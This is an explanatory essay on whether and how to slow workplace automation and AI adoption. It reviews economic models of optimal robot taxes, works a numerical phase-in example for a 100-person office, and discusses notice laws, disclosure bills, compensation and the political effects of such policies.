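People who lose their work to machines usually take a long time to find something as good. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, modelled an economy in which a new machine can do certain jobs and gets cheaper every year. Employers won't pay a worker more than the machine costs, so wages in those jobs fall as its price does, while wages elsewhere rise. Workers move from the affected jobs to other work at a steady rate. Everyone gains in the long run, but workers in the affected jobs are worse off until they move.

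A tax on the machine keeps up the wages of people who still compete with it. For a single automated job, the best tax rate is roughly

(W / M) × (V − 1) × E

W is the total pay of workers still in the job, and M is what employers spend on the machines. V is how much an extra dollar is worth to those workers compared with the average person, and E is the percentage by which their wage falls when employers use 1% more machines. The full formula adds a similar term for workers whose wages the machines raise. If W is twice M, V is 1.2 and E is 0.2, the tax is 8%. The tax fades out as workers leave because it helps fewer people each year, and it is 2% once W has fallen to half of M.

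Lehr and Restrepo applied this to American routine jobs from 1986. People who held such jobs in 1985 had incomes about 16% lower by 2007 than similar workers in other jobs. A loss that large implies that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected work each year, while about another 2% retired. The 2.7% is far below the 13% of customer service representatives who leave their occupation each year, partly because people can leave an occupation for another declining one. An employer can therefore shrink quickly by attrition while many of the people who leave are still in declining work.

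The best tax on automation starts at between 7% and 16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. When they can save, the tax delays all automation for four or five years, which works like announcing the machine's arrival well in advance. Without the tax, affected workers lose 1% to 3% of their lifetime welfare, measured in consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. The tax improves the outcome for affected workers by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

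The argument applies to delaying the use of a technology, not its invention. When Lehr and Restrepo halved the rate at which machines improved in their model, overall welfare fell by 0.42%. Slower invention raises no revenue to share out, and a government that wants a slower transition can tax the machines instead.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that firms automate too fast when displaced workers can't borrow, even if society puts no value on equality. A clerk who expects to earn a normal wage again in five years would like to borrow against it now, but few banks lend to people without work. A dollar lost now therefore hurts the clerk much more than a dollar lost later. Firms ignore this difference because they weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate.

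In the version of the model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to American data, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, reaches 7% after a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain 0.80% in welfare, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Giving displaced workers the same gain through wage supplements would cost the government about $20,000 each.

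*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) has the model closest to attrition, because it ties a robot tax to the careers of people already in routine jobs. In the model, young people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start working and can never switch. The government sees what people earn but not which job they do. If it supports low earners generously, well-paid workers can cut their hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government be more generous.

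Their best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, then zero once the original routine workers have retired. The government has to commit to ending the tax, because it would later be tempted to keep it to help the routine workers of the day. If young people expected that, fewer would choose non-routine work. The plan also assumes that the young have a safe occupation to choose, which is less certain with AI than with robots.

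Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how firms produce things. They calculate the tax mainly from measured wage changes at each income level. Because they also allow for the redistribution that income tax already does, the robot tax they arrive at is small. Their estimate was 3.78% to 6.42% in the April 2022 draft and 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value in the published version, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, so it is sensitive to method. The tax may also fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

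| Model | Why delay helps | Best tax | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers are slow to move to other jobs | 7–16% at first | 2.5% after about 25 years in the lowest case |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | 5–7% | About 25 years |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Today's routine workers can't retrain | 7%, then 3%, then 1% | 30 years |
| Costinot and Werning | Income tax can't fully offset the effect on wages | 1–3.7% | No fixed end |

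A July 2026 preprint, *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, also finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. The analysis covers only the economy after it has settled down, so the result doesn't conflict with a temporary tax.

None of these models distinguishes layoffs from hiring freezes, since workers in them lose out through lower wages. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, comes closer by modeling displaced workers who queue for retraining. If AI eventually takes a share *i* of jobs and spreads along an S-shaped curve at speed *k*, displacement peaks at *i* × *k* / 4 of jobs a year. If the share is 20% and adoption takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% complete (*k* = 0.4), the peak is 2% of jobs a year. If adoption takes half as long, the peak is 4%. The total number of jobs lost is the same, but faster adoption makes the queue longer, and more people permanently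 stop looking for work.

Levy Yeyati concludes that AI should be adopted more slowly than firms choose to adopt it, and that countries with better retraining should adopt it faster than others. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that long queues discourage people and that discouraged people never return to the labour force. The second assumption is too strong, although displaced workers do often leave it.

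### A phase-in with numbers

Suppose an office employs 100 people at $50,000 a year, and new software can do each job for $35,000. The office would save $15,000 per job per year, or 30%, which is the figure Lehr and Restrepo assume for routine work. Each dismissed worker finds a job that pays 16% less and so loses $8,000 a year, or $120,000 if the gap lasts 15 years. People who leave by choice lose nothing.

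As in the earlier example of a mixed workforce, half the staff have a 25% chance of leaving in any year and half have a 5% chance. A phase-in law bans dismissals for a set number of years but lets the office replace each person who leaves with the software. The office then gives up $15,000 a year for each person still there. The table ignores interest.

| Length of phase-in | People dismissed at the end | Savings the employer gives up | Income dismissed workers lose | Total |
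|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $0 | $12.00m | $12.00m |
| 3 years | 64 | $3.87m | $7.68m | $11.55m |
| 5 years | 51 | $5.68m | $6.07m | $11.75m |
| 10 years | 33 | $8.85m | $3.93m | $12.78m |

The total cost is lowest with a three-year phase-in. A five-year phase-in is slightly better than none, and a ten-year one is worse than none. Adding a year lowers the total as long as the share of staff who leave in that year is higher than the annual saving divided by the loss from a dismissal, which here is $15,000 / $120,000, or 12.5%. The leaving rate starts at 15% and drops below 12.5% in the fourth year.

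The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If dismissed workers lost income for only ten years, the threshold would be almost 19%, and even a one-year delay would cost more than it saved. If the software saved only $5,000 per job, the threshold would be about 4%, and the office should wait indefinitely. Delay therefore costs more the better the machine is than the people it replaces.

The employer pays for the delay at first. If it has competitors, customers also pay, because the employer would eventually have passed most of the savings on to them. New workers get nothing from the delay, because the employer uses software to fill every vacancy.

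The example probably overstates the benefit of delay. Of the 36 people who leave during a three-year phase-in, 29 come from the mobile half of the staff, who would have had the least trouble finding work after a dismissal. Most of the people whom dismissal would hurt most are still on staff when the ban ends.

Compensating workers is a serious alternative to slowing automation. The office could give all 100 workers $120,000 on the first day and recover the $12 million from eight years of savings. Lehr and Restrepo accept that a government able to direct payments to the right people would have no reason to slow automation. But it is hard to tell who lost a job to a machine and who lost it for another reason. The US programme for workers displaced by imports pays out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income lost to trade.

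To keep this office's staff in place, a tax would have to make the software as expensive as a person. At $35,000 per job, that means a tax of about 43%. The 7% tax in the models works because their machines start out barely cheaper than workers and improve over many years. If a government waits until AI is far cheaper than people, a small tax will raise some money but do little to delay automation.

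### What each policy protects

Notice laws are the most common way to slow job cuts, but they slow them very little. Federal law requires American employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York requires 90 days from employers with at least 50. If 13% of workers leave each year, only 2% to 3% leave during the notice period. At that rate, cutting a quarter of jobs by attrition would take about two years.

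New York also tried to find out how many layoffs AI causes. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers on its layoff form whether automation was a reason. In the first few months, none of the hundreds of employers that filed notices said yes. The form applies only to mass layoffs, so it doesn't record hiring freezes.

A federal bill proposed in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would go further. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report the jobs they cut and the vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. It had not become law by the start of 2026. Counting unfilled posts would make attrition more visible and give the first official measure of the openings that new workers lose to AI, though companies could easily give another reason for not filling them.

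| Policy | Effect on incumbents | Effect on entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of layoffs | Weeks or months to prepare | None |
| Disclosure of AI-related cuts | Information, but no protection | Makes their loss visible if unfilled posts count |
| Tax on automation | Jobs and wages last longer | Some openings last longer, at the cost of slightly lower output |
| Staffing rules | Protect jobs while the rule lasts | Keep openings, because employers have to refill posts |
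| No-layoff contracts | Strong protection | None, and employers often stop hiring |
| Early pensions | Help older workers most | None, unless the employer refills the post |
| Retraining and local investment | Some help | Some help |

Unions of current workers usually win the policies that do the least for new entrants. The Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960 paid only men who were already fully registered, and the German coal allowance went to older miners. Staffing rules protect both current workers and entrants, but they prevent the savings from automation for as long as they are in force. A rule that kept a person in each of the office's 100 jobs would cost $1.5 million a year.

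Taxes on automation are rare. Beraja and Zorzi list a cut in South Korea's tax credits for automation, a Nevada excise tax on autonomous vehicles and a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one. American tax rules favour automation over hiring, so a government that wanted to slow automation slightly could start by removing that advantage.

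### Whether these policies reduce opposition

A policy can make displaced workers better off without changing how they vote. The political scientist Jane Gingrich found that state benefits seem to have had little effect on the politics of people exposed to automation, according to *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a summary from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body. Gingrich argues that automation pushes people towards the left when they lose income and towards the populist right when they lose status. Her argument fits Kurer's findings about people who stay in routine jobs.

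This result suggests that governments that compensate people only to prevent a backlash may not succeed. It concerns benefits, not the pace of change, so it doesn't show that slowing automation would fail too.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Spain. In 2018 the Socialist government agreed with unions and employers to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. Older miners could retire early, and the government promised €250 million over several years for workers and for investment in the mining towns. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared the change in the Socialist vote in the towns covered by the agreement with that in similar towns without coal mines. In the 2019 election the party gained 1.8 percentage points more in the coal towns.

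That is a small gain, but a loss seemed more likely. Earlier studies found that governments lose votes where trade destroys local jobs, and here the government itself was closing the main employer. Bolet and colleagues think the unions made the difference, because they had helped negotiate the agreement and told people it was good. The investment in the towns may also have mattered, since it benefited residents who had never worked in a mine.

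The Spanish result covers one election, held soon after the deal, when most of the promised money had not yet been paid, so we can't tell from it whether the towns stayed loyal. The deal was also about climate policy and a small industry.

The two findings are still fairly compatible. Ordinary benefits come with no explanation of which loss they compensate for. The Spanish miners got a specific deal from a government they could name, and people they trusted approved it. AI mostly affects office workers, and few of them have a union that could negotiate such a deal or vouch for it.

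*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, reviews research in which citizens wanted to slow technological change, regulate AI or protect jobs, as well as compensate those who lose out. Workers who worry about technology tend to favour slowing it, but the wider public has shown weak support for slowing its use at work, at least in research from before the recent rise in concern about AI. Phase-ins, like attrition, have not been tested for their effect on backlash.

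### Competitors, customers and software that anyone can use

The models of Lehr and Restrepo and of Beraja and Zorzi don't include a foreign rival that automates without paying the tax. In the office example, such a rival's costs would be 30% lower. If customers could switch to it, the office would lose them during the phase-in and might then dismiss everyone at once, causing the layoffs the law was supposed to prevent. Ships avoided Britain's protected dockers by using Felixstowe, and customer service is much easier to move than a port's berths. Phase-ins are therefore safer for work that has to happen locally, such as driving, nursing or running a shop.

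Rivals at home can cause the same problem. A new company that starts with ten people and AI software has no existing jobs to phase out, so a ban on dismissals doesn't slow it down. It can undercut an older competitor that is still paying 80 people until they leave. A tax on the software would at least treat both companies alike.

Customers also lose out while they wait. Lehr and Restrepo calculate the loss at 1% to 2% of the welfare of everyone outside the affected jobs, which is modest if the transition really is smoother. The estimate counts only the benefit of cheaper output. If software diagnoses illness better than the people it would replace, delay also harms patients' health, and we can't decide whether to wait by considering only clerks' wages. Voters may also notice prices before they notice job openings that never appeared.

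The greatest practical difficulty in taxing AI is that a single product can affect workers in different ways. An inspector can count robots on a factory floor, but the same chatbot may help one clerk work faster, do the whole job of another and write personal messages for a third. Lehr and Restrepo say their model doesn't describe technologies that directly help skilled workers, so in principle the tax should fall only on uses that replace workers. Their best rates also differ by occupation: the lowest estimates for 1996 were 4.5% for technology that replaced clerks and 6.1% for technology that replaced production workers. To apply such a tax to AI, a tax office would have to know who was using the software and whether it was replacing them.

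Workers can also adopt AI without their employer deciding to. If staff use chatbots to finish in four days what used to take five, the employer needs fewer of them even though it has bought nothing. A tax on the employer's purchases would miss this, and the only visible event might be a vacancy that the employer doesn't fill. Dismissals are much easier to regulate because each one involves a named person and a date. A government that tries to slow AI will therefore probably end up restricting layoffs, which pushes employers further towards attrition and does not help people entering the workforce.
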